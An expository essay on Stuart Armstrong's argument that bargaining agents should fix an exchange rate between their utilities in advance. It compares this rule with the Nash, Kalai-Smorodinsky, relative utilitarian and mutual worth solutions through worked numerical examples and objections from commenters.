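# Stuart Armstrong's "Tell Me What I Mean to You": Fixing the Relative Weight of Utilities Before Bargaining

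## Why utilities have no common scale, and two ways to bargain without one

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how agents might share the gains from an agreement that each is free to refuse. In "If You Don't Know the Name of the Game, Just Tell Me What I Mean to You", a 2010 post on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and decision-making, Stuart Armstrong considers two agents who know they will soon have to strike a deal but don't know what the options will be. He argues that they should commit in advance to one exchange rate between their utilities and, whichever game turns up, choose the outcome with the largest weighted sum. He proves that they need some such rate to avoid wasting possible gains, but his proof doesn't determine which one.

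Standard economic theory gives different people's utilities no common unit, so an economist's first objection is likely to be that there is no exchange rate to fix. Armstrong knew this and gave the background in a companion post, "Let's Split the Cake". Its one worked example shows both the difficulty and the two best-known ways around it.

### What preferences leave open

A utility function represents an agent's preferences by assigning numbers to outcomes and to gambles between them. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, explains the idea with a Mr. Smith who may expect a Buick, a Cadillac, or a coin toss between the two. The utility of a gamble must equal the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. If a function u meets that condition and ranks everything as Smith does, so does au + b, for any positive a and any b, and no choice Smith could make would distinguish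 the two functions.

Armstrong's example has two players and five pure outcomes, each written as player 1's utility followed by player 2's: (−1, 2), (2, 10), (4, 9), (5, 7) and (6, 3). The 4 in (4, 9) means only that player 1 is indifferent between that outcome and some gambles, such as a 5/7 chance of (6, 3) with a 2/7 chance of (−1, 2), because 5/7 × 6 − 2/7 × 1 = 4. Multiplying all of player 1's utilities by five gives −5, 10, 20, 25 and 30. The same gamble now averages 20, as does the outcome that was (4, 9), so player 1 is still indifferent.

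The players can also agree to draw lots. For instance, a fair coin toss between (2, 10) and (6, 3) has expected utilities (4, 6.5). On a graph, the pairs they can reach this way fill a pentagon with the five outcomes as its corners, called the feasible set. An outcome is Pareto optimal when no feasible alternative makes one player better off without making the other worse off. The coin toss is not Pareto optimal, since (4, 9) is as good for player 1 and better for player 2. The Pareto optimal outcomes form the upper right boundary of the pentagon, which runs from (2, 10) through (4, 9) and (5, 7) to (6, 3). A sensible bargain should lie on that boundary, but it is hard to say where.

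One natural idea is to take the largest total.

| Outcome | Plain sum | Sum with player 1's utility times five | Gains over (−1, 4) | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | 1 | −3 | (0, −2) | player 2 refuses |
| (2, 10) | 12 | 20 | (3, 6) | 18 |
| (4, 9) | 13 | 29 | (5, 5) | 25 |
| (5, 7) | 12 | 32 | (6, 3) | 18 |
| (6, 3) | 9 | 33 | (7, −1) | player 2 refuses |

The plain sum is largest at (4, 9). Multiplying player 1's utilities by five moves the maximum to (6, 3), player 1's favorite, though nobody's preferences have changed. If w is the factor on player 1's utilities, every corner of the boundary has the largest sum for some w: (2, 10) when w is below 1/2, (4, 9) between 1/2 and 2, (5, 7) between 2 and 4, and (6, 3) above 4.

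Requiring equal utilities doesn't solve the problem. On the original numbers, the Pareto-optimal point with equal utilities is (5.4, 5.4), a lottery between (5, 7) and (6, 3). Adding 5 to each of player 1's utilities, which again changes no preference, moves the point of equality to the outcome that was (4, 9) and is now (9, 9). Adding 8 instead moves it to the outcome that was originally (2, 10), the worst Pareto-optimal outcome for player 1. Players who could choose their own numbers would overstate them under the largest-sum rule and understate them under the equality rule.

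Armstrong concludes that a valid bargaining method must give the same answer however each player shifts their utilities or scales them by a positive factor. The algebra shows that preferences over gambles contain no comparison between people, but it does not rule out comparing them in other ways. If a bargain put one person's eyesight and another's parking space at stake, few people would hesitate to say whose stake was larger. This kind of bargaining theory starts by assuming that there is no common scale, to see how far one can get without such judgments.

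### Nash's product rule

Shifts are the easier half of the problem. Both standard solutions measure each player's gains from a disagreement point, the utilities that the players get if they reach no deal, so any constant that a player has added cancels out. Armstrong sets this point at (−1, 4), which lies outside the pentagon. When a reader asked why, he replied that he wanted to emphasize how arbitrary it was. The theorems require a feasible disagreement point, but adding (−1, 4), and lotteries that include it, to the feasible set meets this requirement without changing the Pareto-optimal boundary.

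The Nash solution is the feasible outcome that maximizes the product of the two players' gains over the disagreement point, among outcomes that leave neither player below it. In the example this is (4, 9), where each player gains 5 and the product is 25. No lottery gives a larger product. Multiplying all of player 1's utilities by five multiplies every product by five, so the ranking of outcomes stays the same.

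Many other formulas are also unaffected by rescaling, so that property alone doesn't justify using the product. Nash argued that no other rule meets a short list of conditions, which *Bargaining Solutions* (Demuynck, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, states as four axioms. The bargain must be Pareto optimal. It must not depend on the scale or zero point of either utility function. The players must gain equally in a perfectly symmetric problem, a condition Nash understood as equality of bargaining skill. Finally, under the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the agreement must stay the same if the feasible set shrinks but still contains the agreed outcome.

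Armstrong's numbers can illustrate the proof. Dividing both players' gains by five turns (4, 9) into (1, 1), (2, 10) into (0.6, 1.2), and (5, 7) into (1.2, 0.6). Neither of the last two pairs adds up to more than 2. If some feasible point did, a lottery with a small chance of that point and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above 1, so (1, 1) would not be the maximum. Everything both players would accept therefore lies inside the triangle of non-negative pairs whose sum is at most 2. The triangle is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality leave (1, 1) as its only solution. Cutting the triangle back to the real feasible set keeps (1, 1) available, so by the independence axiom it is still the solution.

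Nash's product rule does not always choose the trade with the largest total gain. In his example, Bill and Jack can barter some small goods but have no money. Under the rule, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, and their gains are 12 and 5. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, the gains would be 14 and 4. The total would be higher, but the product would fall from 60 to 56. The total has no meaning here, because Bill's and Jack's utilities have no common unit. If they had money, and both valued small sums in proportion to their size, money would provide that unit. Nash's solution would then be to make the trade with the largest total gain and split the profit equally.

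### Kalai and Smorodinsky's proportional rule

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also singles out exactly one solution. Their rule uses the utopia point, the pair formed by each player's best attainable utility. The players usually cannot both get their best at once, so this point usually lies outside the feasible set. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the Pareto-optimal outcome on the straight line from the disagreement point to the utopia point. Each player therefore gets the same fraction of their largest possible gain over the disagreement point. A fraction has no units, so rescaling the utilities does not change the solution either.

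To apply it, one has to decide which outcomes count toward a player's best. Player 1's highest utility anywhere in the pentagon is 6, but player 2 would walk away from (6, 3), because disagreement is worth 4. Demuynck excludes every outcome that either player would refuse. So, according to a blog summary of the 1975 paper, *Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems* (2015), did the original. Player 1's best acceptable outcome is then (5.75, 4), a lottery with a 3/4 chance of (6, 3) and a 1/4 chance of (5, 7). Player 2's best is (2, 10). The utopia point is therefore (5.75, 10), which would mean gains of 6.75 and 6, and the line toward it crosses the boundary at about (4.19, 8.62). The players reach that point with a lottery that has roughly an 81% chance of (4, 9) and a 19% chance of (5, 7). Each ends up with 77% of the best possible gain, whereas the Nash solution leaves player 1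 with 74% and player 2 with 83%. (If every feasible outcome counted, the utopia point would be (6, 10) and the answer would move slightly, to (4.25, 8.5).)

Both solutions satisfy Pareto optimality, symmetry and independence of scale, but they differ in their fourth axiom. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule replaces the independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity, which requires that neither player end up worse off if the feasible set grows while the utopia point stays the same. Each set of four axioms allows only one rule, and the two rules differ, so no rule satisfies all five axioms.

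The case for monotonicity rests on an example in which the Nash solution violates it, which the blog summary reproduces. The disagreement point is (0, 0), and the players choose among (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and lotteries between them. The Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). If (1, 0.7) replaces the third outcome, then whatever player 1 gets, player 2 can get at least as much as before. Yet the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), so player 2 drops from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution rises from 0.75 each to about 0.77 each.

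Armstrong has his own objection to the independence axiom. If we delete (2, 10) from his five outcomes, the Nash solution stays at (4, 9), as the axiom requires. But (4, 9) is now the best outcome player 2 could get and the worst Pareto-optimal outcome for player 1, so player 2 has conceded nothing. Armstrong thinks calling this a bargain goes against human intuition. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) argues more generally that when the feasible set shrinks, the balance of bargaining power may shift considerably, and the axiom prevents a solution from reflecting the shift.

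Nash's defense was that if two rational people agree that (4, 9) is fair when (2, 10) is also available, they should be willing to promise each other not to pursue (2, 10). Since they weren't going to choose (2, 10) anyway, the promise gives them no reason to reopen the deal. This is a good argument if fairness is a property of the outcome itself, but it is much weaker if fairness depends on what each side gave up to get there, because player 2 gave up (2, 10), so that option was relevant all along.

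Treutlein (2023) criticizes the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of how agents who cannot communicate might still cooperate. He finds the independence axiom appealing and doubts that giving each side an equal fraction of its best case has much to do with fairness. He thinks splitting gains equally makes sense only when some common currency is worth the same to both sides, and arbitrary utility functions offer no such currency. He also describes a case in which three players divide one unit of surplus between two goals, one of which two players share. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each goal half, as if the pair were one person, while Nash's product rule gives the shared goal two thirds. Nash's rule also has support from outside the axioms. Treutlein notes that in a well-known model where two players take turns making offers and each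 refusal risks ending the talks, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution as that risk goes to zero.

Neither rule is obviously right, and they give similar solutions in Armstrong's example. More important for his purposes, both rules derive their scale from the particular game being played. With all five outcomes available, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule treats 6.75 units of player 1's utility as equal to 6 units of player 2's. If (2, 10) is removed, it treats the same 6.75 units as equal to only 5, and the solution shifts to about (4.47, 8.05). The exchange rate between the players' utilities has changed with the available outcomes, even though their preferences have not. Armstrong objects that such changes leave both players worse off when they have to choose a rule before they know the game.

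## Bargaining before the game is known: the argument for one fixed exchange rate

In Armstrong's example, two players can agree on 1 euro for player 1 and 3 for player 2, on 2 euros each, or on 3 euros for player 1 and 1 for player 2. They can also agree that player 1 gets an aircraft carrier and player 2 gets nothing. If they fail to agree, neither gets anything. Armstrong doesn't price the carrier, so suppose it is worth 1,000 euros and each player's utility is the value in euros of what they receive. The possible agreements are then (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) and (1000, 0), and the disagreement point is (0, 0).

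The players can beat the equal split by taking (1, 3) with one chance in 999 of getting the carrier, (1000, 0), instead. Player 1 then expects 2 euros and player 2 expects 2.997. The Pareto-optimal outcomes are therefore the lotteries between (1, 3) and (1000, 0). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is about (500.25, 1.50), very nearly an even chance of each, and the Nash solution is about (500, 1.50). The Nash solution gives player 1 slightly less and has a slightly lower total, although Armstrong remarks in passing that it does better here. For any carrier value V of at least 4 euros, player 1 gets V/2 under Nash's rule and V²/(2V − 1) under Kalai and Smorodinsky's, which is always more. A more expensive carrier therefore wouldn't make the remark correct.

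Suppose a coin toss will decide which player has the carrier option, and the two must choose a bargaining rule before the toss. Under either standard rule, each player has an even chance of getting about 500 euros or about 1.50 euros, for an expected value of about 251 euros. If they agree instead that whoever has the option takes the carrier, each expects 500 euros. Both standard rules are Pareto optimal in each game, but players who use them give up about half of what they could expect.

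### The theorem and its converse

Armstrong calls such a situation a great game. The players will face one of several games, and game j has probability pⱼ. If their rule gives them utilities (aⱼ, bⱼ) in game j, their expected utilities in the great game are a = Σpⱼaⱼ and b = Σpⱼbⱼ. Since the players can draw lots within each game, the feasible set of the great game is convex, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

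Under the fixed-rate sum rule, the players choose a number μ in advance and then pick the outcome with the largest U1 + μU2 in whichever game they face. Armstrong first proves that this is Pareto optimal in the great game whenever μ is positive. Let the rule give utilities (aⱼ, bⱼ) in game j, which has probability pⱼ, and expected utilities (a, b) overall. Suppose another plan, with utilities (xⱼ, yⱼ) in game j and expected utilities (x, y), were better for one player and no worse for the other. Then x + μy would be larger than a + μb. But the players took the largest weighted sum in every game, so aⱼ + μbⱼ ≥ xⱼ + μyⱼ for each j. Multiplying by pⱼ and summing over j gives a + μb ≥ x + μy, a contradiction.

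Conversely, every Pareto-optimal plan for the great game is a fixed-rate sum rule for some μ. If a Pareto-optimal plan has expected utilities (a, b), no feasible point lies above and to the right of (a, b). The feasible set and the region above and to the right of that point are both convex and don't overlap, so some straight line through (a, b) separates them. The line cannot slope upward, or it would cut into that region, so its equation is U1 + μU2 = a + μb for some μ between zero and infinity, and no feasible point has a larger weighted sum.

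The plan also maximizes U1 + μU2 within each game that has a positive probability. If such a game k had an outcome with a larger weighted sum than the planned one, the players could switch to it in game k and leave everything else alone. This would raise the weighted sum for the great game by pₖ times the difference, which is impossible because the plan already achieves the maximum.

Without a fixed rate, the relative weight of the players' euros in the carrier example depends on the coin. When player 1 has the option, both standard solutions mix (1, 3) and (1000, 0). Such a mixture maximizes U1 + μU2 only if the two outcomes tie, which happens at μ = 333, so one euro of player 2's counts as much as 333 of player 1's. When player 2 has the option, the same reasoning gives μ = 1/333, which reverses the weights. Any fixed μ between 1/333 and 333 would spare the players a large loss by giving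 the carrier to whoever has the option, so the exact rate hardly matters here.

The converse depends on lotteries. In *A new bargaining solution for finite offer spaces*, De Jonge (2023) notes that classical solutions such as Nash's assume a continuous space of outcomes, and instead studies negotiations with a finite list of offers. Suppose the only offers are (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), and the players cannot draw lots. (4, 4) is Pareto optimal, but it isn't the maximum for any μ, because it beats (10, 0) only if μ is at least 3/2 and (0, 10) only if μ is at most 2/3. Uncertainty about the game can partly replace the missing lotteries. If the players face one of two equally likely games with these same offers, they can agree on (10, 0) in one and (0, 10) in the other. Each then expects 5, so (4, 4) is no longer efficient.

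### What kind of number μ is

Since the scale of each utility function is arbitrary, μ has to convert one player's scale into the other's, so it cannot be a bare number like 1 or 7. If player 2 starts counting in cents instead of euros, player 2's utilities become 100 times larger, and μ must fall from 1 to 0.01 for the players to make the same choices. In an addendum, Armstrong defines μ as a function of the two chosen scales that compensates for any rescaling. He adds that it would be foolish to fix μ as a number and then let the players rescale their utilities. Adding a constant to either utility changes every weighted sum by the same amount, so it requires no change to μ.

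At μ = 0 the players maximize player 1's utility and ignore player 2's. Armstrong defines μ = ∞ as the case where 1/μ is zero, so only player 2's utility counts. The proof of efficiency doesn't cover these extremes, because a player whose utility has no weight could lose something without the other player gaining anything. The players can prevent this by breaking ties in favor of the player whose utility has no weight.

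Ties can also occur at ordinary rates. If two players split 10 euros, value money linearly and use μ = 1, every split gives the same sum of utilities. Armstrong assumes that each rule comes with a method for breaking ties. When μ is positive and finite, any such method gives an efficient outcome, but the players may care a lot about which one they use.

The theorem also applies to a series of games, as long as the games are independent. Two successive games for 10 euros are independent if utility is linear over such amounts. Armstrong's example of dependent games is a game for a left shoe followed by one for the right shoe. A player who has won the left shoe is likely to value the right one much more. The proof then fails, because it assumes that changing the outcome of one game doesn't affect the value of the others. The players could still maximize U1 + μU2 over complete plans for both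 shoes, but not one game at a time.

### Why keep the bargain after the coin has landed?

In the longest exchange under the post, a commenter called Perplexed, who had studied economics, argued that Armstrong had found nothing wrong with the standard solutions. Players who wait for the toss reach a bargain that is Pareto optimal given what they then know. Players who settle earlier know less, so a different bargain is Pareto optimal for them. In Perplexed's view, treating efficiency as a fixed property of a bargain mistakes a fact about the players' knowledge for a fact about the world. Armstrong agreed that the standard solutions are efficient in a single game, but he objected to using them separately in each part of a larger one.

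Armstrong added that he had not assumed dynamic consistency, the property of carrying out one's earlier plan whatever one learns. He had asked only for Pareto optimality in the great game, which turned out to require dynamic consistency, and he thought this was a cool result. Perplexed found it puzzling and asked why the players should stick to the old terms if new information makes a new bargain attractive. Perplexed argued that people invented fairness so that those with different aims could cooperate, and that a player held to the old terms may have no reason to cooperate except a promise made in "younger and more ignorant days".

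Another commenter compared Armstrong's argument to a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Someone tosses a fair coin and, on tails, asks you for a modest payment. On heads, you would have received a large prize, but only if you would have paid on tails. Once you have seen tails, paying only loses you money, but before the toss you would want to be someone who pays. The player without the carrier option is in a similar position. That player would get about 1.50 euros by holding out for a new deal under one of the standard rules, and gets nothing by keeping the agreement. But anyone known in advance to hold out could not have had an even chance of 1,000 euros.

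Armstrong explains why both players would sign beforehand, but not why the loser would keep the agreement, since the loser has a veto and gains nothing by agreeing. Bargaining theory normally answers this by assuming that commitments are enforceable, as Perplexed acknowledged. With enforcement, the arrangement is like fire insurance, where a homeowner whose house didn't burn down cannot ask for the premium back. Without it, each player must be disposed to keep such agreements and be able to recognize that disposition in the other. Armstrong had in mind agents who follow updateless decision theory, which recommends acting on the policy one would have chosen before learning anything.

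### Applying Nash's rule once

The carrier example counts against settling each game separately, but not against the Nash solution itself. In an appendix about a later proposal of Armstrong's, Treutlein points out that agents can include their uncertainty about the game in the feasible set and apply Nash's rule once, to the whole lottery. The result is Pareto optimal according to their own beliefs.

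By Armstrong's converse, the Nash solution of the great game must correspond to some fixed rate. Let the game have disagreement point (d₁, d₂) and Nash solution (a, b). If the players' expected utilities change by small amounts Δ₁ and Δ₂, the product of their gains changes by about (b − d₂)Δ₁ + (a − d₁)Δ₂. No feasible change can make this positive, because the Nash solution maximizes the product. Dividing by b − d₂ shows that (a, b) maximizes U1 + μU2, with μ = (a − d₁)/(b − d₂).

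With a fair coin, the solution for the whole lottery is (500, 500), so μ is 1 and whoever has the carrier option takes it. By symmetry, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the same result when the players apply it once. If the coin gives player 1 the option 90% of the time, the Nash solution is (900, 100) and μ is 9. Player 2's utility gets more weight because player 2 expects less, but whoever has the carrier option still takes it. Treutlein also observes that every point on a Pareto frontier maximizes some weighted sum, so maximizing a sum is no reason to prefer a solution. Armstrong's theorem rules out letting the weights vary from game to game.

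### Players who disagree about which game is coming

All of this assumes that the players agree on the probabilities of the games. If they disagree, the fixed-rate rules may not be Pareto optimal in the eyes of both players, as a small example shows. Armstrong said otherwise in a comment on his cake post.

| Game | Possible outcomes | Player 1's probability | Player 2's probability | Outcome with μ = 1 | Better choice for both |
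|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) or (0, 1.1) | 90% | 10% | (0, 1.1) | (1, 0) |
| B | (1.1, 0) or (0, 1) | 10% | 90% | (1.1, 0) | (0, 1) |

With μ = 1, each player wins only in the game they think unlikely, so each expects 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11. If they reverse both choices, each wins in the game they think likely and expects 0.9. No other fixed rate gives both players close to 0.9. Player 1 wins both games when μ is below about 0.91, and player 2 wins both when μ is above 1.1. At either boundary, however the tie is broken, one player still expects at most 0.11.

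The proof multiplies each game's weighted sum by a single probability, so it fails when the players assign different probabilities to the games. If player 1 gives game j probability pⱼ and player 2 gives it qⱼ, the quantity to maximize is Σ(pⱼaⱼ + μqⱼbⱼ). This equals Σpⱼ(aⱼ + μ(qⱼ/pⱼ)bⱼ), so the efficient weight on player 2's utility in game j is μqⱼ/pⱼ. With μ = 1, this weight is 1/9 in game A and 9 in game B, which produces the better choices in the table.

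Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves a more general version for a machine that two players build to act for them over several steps. He assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A policy is Pareto optimal for them only if the machine uses each player's own beliefs to judge what is good for that player, and multiplies each player's initial weight by the probability that player had assigned to what the machine has observed. A player who predicted the observations better therefore gains influence. If the players' beliefs agree, their relative weights stay fixed, and the machine maximizes the usual weighted sum. In Critch's example, Alice is 90% sure that the machine's sensors will show a cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that the tint will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Giving Alice the whole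 cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green is worth 27 to each player by that player's own beliefs, while an equal split is worth 20. Critch shows that every policy with fixed weights is worse than this for at least one of them.

He describes such a policy as settling a bet, which may be a reason to doubt it. Someone who thinks games A and B are equally likely would expect each player to get 0.55 from the fixed rate and only 0.50 from the bet. Both players prefer the bet, but only because each thinks the other is wrong. Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish two versions of the principle that society should respect unanimous preferences. The ex ante version concerns preferences before the uncertainty is resolved, and it favors the bet. The ex post version concerns preferences afterwards, when the players in this example never agree because one player's win is always the other's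 loss. Armstrong's rule can therefore be defended for players with different beliefs, but only by giving up the ex ante standard he used to argue against game-by-game bargaining.

### How new was the result?

In the discussion, Armstrong said he had two major new results, that the standard bargaining solutions are inefficient under uncertainty and that every efficient rule maximizes a weighted sum of utilities. He had not found either in the literature, though he admitted he had not searched it fully. A commenter, Perplexed, thought the weighted-sum result too trivial to mention. That result is much older than the post.

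The best-known result similar to Armstrong's is John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. In Treutlein's version, a compromise utility function must never rank one option below another if every individual finds it at least as good. Any such function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with no negative weights. Harsanyi starts from a single set of social preferences that obeys the rules of expected utility, while Armstrong needs only two players who don't want to waste expected gains. Treutlein also proves that when each agent's contribution simply adds to everyone's total, agents acting separately in different places must all maximize the same weighted sum to reach a Pareto-optimal result. If we replace the agents' contributions with games weighted by their probabilities, this is essentially Armstrong's theorem. Different beliefs cause trouble here too. Mongin and Pivato report that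 Harsanyi's theorems don't extend well to Savage's framework, in which probabilities are personal.

The closest precedent is Myerson's (1981) *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, which considers rules that pick one point from any convex set of utilities. It proves that a rule which is both linear and Pareto optimal must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximizes a weighted sum. A rule is linear if the players expect the same utilities whether they apply it once to a lottery over games or wait and apply it to the game they get. A linear, Pareto-optimal rule is therefore efficient in every great game even when the players wait, and Armstrong's converse then gives the weighted sum. Armstrong's central idea is the same, but he assumes less, since he needs efficiency only in the great game at hand. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) later showed that, for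 two players, the linear rules that meet a weak efficiency condition are exactly the utilitarian ones that break ties in an egalitarian way.

Myerson's second theorem bears on the proposal to apply Nash's rule once. It replaces linearity with concavity, the weaker requirement that no player loses by settling early. Together with Pareto optimality and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, this leaves only utilitarian and egalitarian rules. Nash's rule is neither, and a player can lose by using it early. Suppose there is an even chance that two players will split 1 euro, and an even chance that they will face a single possible deal worth 10 euros to player 1 and 10 cents to player 2. If they wait to learn which case they face, they split the euro equally and player 1 expects 5.25 euros. If they apply Nash's rule to the whole lottery, player 2 gets the entire euro as compensation for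 the lopsided deal, and player 1 expects 5 euros. Both arrangements are efficient, so the players cannot use efficiency to choose between them.

Economists had also connected this to unknown future bargains before Armstrong wrote. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, credits Myerson with showing that maximizing the sum is the only solution that is independent of timing in lotteries over future bargaining problems. Pivato also shows that a person who expects a long series of such problems, and is equally likely to be in any role (for instance, employer or employee), does best if everyone maximizes the plain sum, because her expected utility is the average over the roles. He objects, however, that a plain sum presupposes comparable utilities. He therefore recommends the relative utilitarian solution, which rescales each player's gains in every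 game so that the best acceptable outcome counts as 1, and then maximizes the sum.

*Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* (2018) says that the relative utilitarian solution is efficient over lotteries of future problems in a way that the standard Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are not. This cannot be true of every lottery, because Armstrong's converse rules out a scale that changes with the game. In the carrier game, the rescaled sum is 1 for the carrier and 1.001 for (1, 3), so the players would turn the carrier down, and before the coin toss each would expect 2 euros instead of 500.

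Armstrong's theorem is therefore not new. He contributes an elementary proof that works directly with incomparable utilities, and an example that clearly shows what players lose by changing rates. Like Harsanyi and Myerson, he leaves the weights open, and he ends his post by conceding that the players will have to bargain over μ.

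## Setting the exchange rate between two agents

Players who accept Armstrong's theorem still have to agree on μ, and each wants the other's utility to count for as little as possible. They settle μ only once, so the advantage of a fixed rate across many possible games doesn't help them choose it. Armstrong's 2010 post suggests three ways to choose it. The players could bargain over μ with the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They could derive it from the value they both put on a common currency, such as dollars or euros. Or they could choose μ by maximizing another weighted sum, but they would then have to agree on an exchange rate for that sum.

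The first suggestion produces a rate, but the rate depends on the games the players expect. In the aircraft carrier example, Nash's rule gave a μ of 1 with a fair coin and 9 with a biased one.

A common currency seems more neutral, but the players may have several to choose from. Suppose both value euros and liters of water linearly, and a liter is worth one euro to player 1 and three euros to player 2. If a euro is to count the same whoever gets it, all the water should go to player 2. If a liter is to count the same, all the euros should go to player 1. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, work out when a group's preferences allow a common unit. The unit can be any operation that adds an amount t to a social state and raises everyone's utility by exactly t, whatever the starting point, so it need not be a physical good. Some groups have no such unit, and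 others have several, which generally lead to different weighted sums. Choosing among them takes further economic or moral judgment. For people who maximize expected utility, they show that Harsanyi's weighted sum, relative utilitarianism and Nash's product differ only in the common unit they use. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) builds a common scale for two agents by using the same underlying measure to represent both sets of preferences, but someone has to supply the measure.

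### The mutual worth solution

Armstrong made his own proposal in *Gains from trade* (2013). About a year earlier, researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where he worked, had begun looking for a single way to resolve negotiations or merge moral theories. They thought everyone should maximize a weighted sum of utilities, but they had found problems with every way of choosing the weights and had made no progress on what to do when one side is much more powerful.

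Armstrong's example pairs a New Republic that spans a galaxy with a slug that may own one leaf. If they scale their utilities without regard to power, a sizable fraction of the galaxy's production will go toward satisfying the slug. The Republic would never accept this. Armstrong adds that equal weights don't make sense even if they sound fair, because the Republic's preferences combine those of countless individuals.

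Armstrong suggests that the two sides are really trading access to each other's decisions. Once the Republic adds the slug's utility function to its own, the slug's preferences influence everything the Republic does. He therefore proposes scaling each side's utility to be 0 at the disagreement point and 1 if that side had complete control of the other's decisions. The mutual worth solution is the outcome with the largest sum of these scaled utilities. If player i has utility dᵢ at the disagreement point and Mᵢ with complete control, the exchange rate is μ = (M₁ − d₁)/(M₂ − d₂). This is the ratio of the most each player could gain, whereas Nash's rate is the ratio of what they actually gain. The two rates can be close, as in the carrier game with the biased coin, where the mutual worth rate is about 8.8.

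Suppose the Republic has a million leaves' worth of resources and both sides value leaves linearly. The Republic would gain one leaf by controlling the slug, and the slug would gain a million by controlling the Republic. A leaf for the Republic then counts a million times as much as a leaf for the slug. Armstrong thinks this is right, given the difference in power.

The rule needs a definite disagreement point, which Armstrong assumes without explaining where it comes from. He thinks threats differ from offers in their effect on the status quo, which a credible threat makes worse for the other side and a credible offer improves.

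The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution uses the same scale if each player's best outcome is chosen from all feasible outcomes, but it gives both players the same fraction of their largest possible gain. In Armstrong's cake example, that fraction is 0.75. The mutual worth solution is (4, 9), which gives player 1 0.71 of the largest possible gain and player 2 0.83, raising the sum of the two fractions from 1.50 to 1.55. The relative utilitarian solution that Pivato recommends is nearly the same as the mutual worth solution, but it considers only outcomes that both players would accept. The mutual worth solution can leave a player worse off than no deal.

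### Is the larger sum worth the risk?

Armstrong defends maximizing the sum by arguing that players who don't know whom they will meet should expect to do better with it. He assumes that a player is as likely to face a given situation as the same situation with the roles reversed. Let the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution give each side h, and let the mutual worth solution give them x and y. The player then expects h under the first rule and (x + y)/2 under the second. Since (h, h) is feasible and x + y is the largest feasible sum, (x + y)/2 is at least h.

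Armstrong uses the same reasoning to justify outcomes where one player loses. If the highest available sum is at (1/2, −1/4), a player who refuses to lose saves 1/4 in one role but gives up 1/2 in the other. Neither player can score above 1, and the chosen sum can't be lower than the disagreement point's 0, so neither can lose more than they would have gained from complete control of the other side, which for the Republic is a leaf's worth.

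A commenter objected that x and y have different scales in different encounters, so averaging them is meaningless. Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory, raised a case in the same discussion, and a variant of it shows how serious the problem is. Alice owns 1 unit of a resource and is equally likely to meet someone with 10 units or someone with 0.1. Everyone values the resource linearly, and they can only transfer it. Against the richer partner, the sum of the scaled gains is largest when Alice gives up everything. Her scaled gain is then −0.1 and her partner's is 1. Against the poorer partner, she takes everything, so her scaled gain is 1 and her partner's is −0.1. The encounters are mirror images, as Armstrong's argument requires, and Alice's average scaled gain is 0.45. But in units of the resource, she loses 1 half the time and gains 0.1 the other half, so she loses 0.45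 on average. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, nobody would have transferred anything.

Armstrong replied that he was assuming maximum ignorance about future partners, and that a player could meet both a situation and its mirror image at either scale. He agreed that Alice would prefer one of the standard rules if she knew what she faced. When pressed, he described his argument as "a proof based on premises of uncertain validity".

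Pivato had already proved a version with explicit premises, again for someone who is equally likely to take any role in a long series of problems. It assumes that each problem is drawn at random with everyone's largest gain set to 1, that the factors converting these gains into actual utilities are drawn independently of the problem, and that the average factor is the same for every role. The relative utilitarian solution then gives this person the highest expected utility of any rule that ignores rescaling. Pivato calls these assumptions fairly restrictive. Without them, the best rule may need different weights for different problems. Alice's case violates them because she has the most to gain exactly when she is the weaker party. Powerful and weak agents will usually differ in this way, so the theorem doesn't help much with the problem of power that Armstrong set out to solve.

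Armstrong wants two agents to fix their exchange rate for all their future dealings, which agrees with his 2010 theorem. But the rate would still differ from partner to partner. He didn't know whether the order in which several agents meet and merge their utilities matters, and he considered this the most important question for further research.

### Wei Dai's counterexamples

Wei Dai asked what the rule does in two very simple cases. The table shows both with specific numbers, and also includes a treasure hunt that another commenter suggested.

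| Case | Holdings without a deal | Gain from complete control | Holdings under the mutual worth solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Carol value the resource linearly | 1.1 and 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 2.1 and 0 |
| Alice values it linearly, Bob is nearly satiated | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 1.9 |
| Alice and Bob can find treasure worth 10 to either | 0 and 2 | 10 and 8 | 0 and 10 |

Alice has slightly more than Carol, so she has slightly less to gain from control, and each unit she gets counts for slightly more. The rule therefore gives her everything. If Carol had started with 1.2 units, she would have taken everything instead. Another commenter noticed that this can make Alice refuse a gift that would benefit both of them, unless they have fixed the disagreement point beforehand. If someone offers her 0.5 units on condition that Carol gets 0.7, accepting makes Carol the richer of the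 two, and the rule then gives Carol everything.

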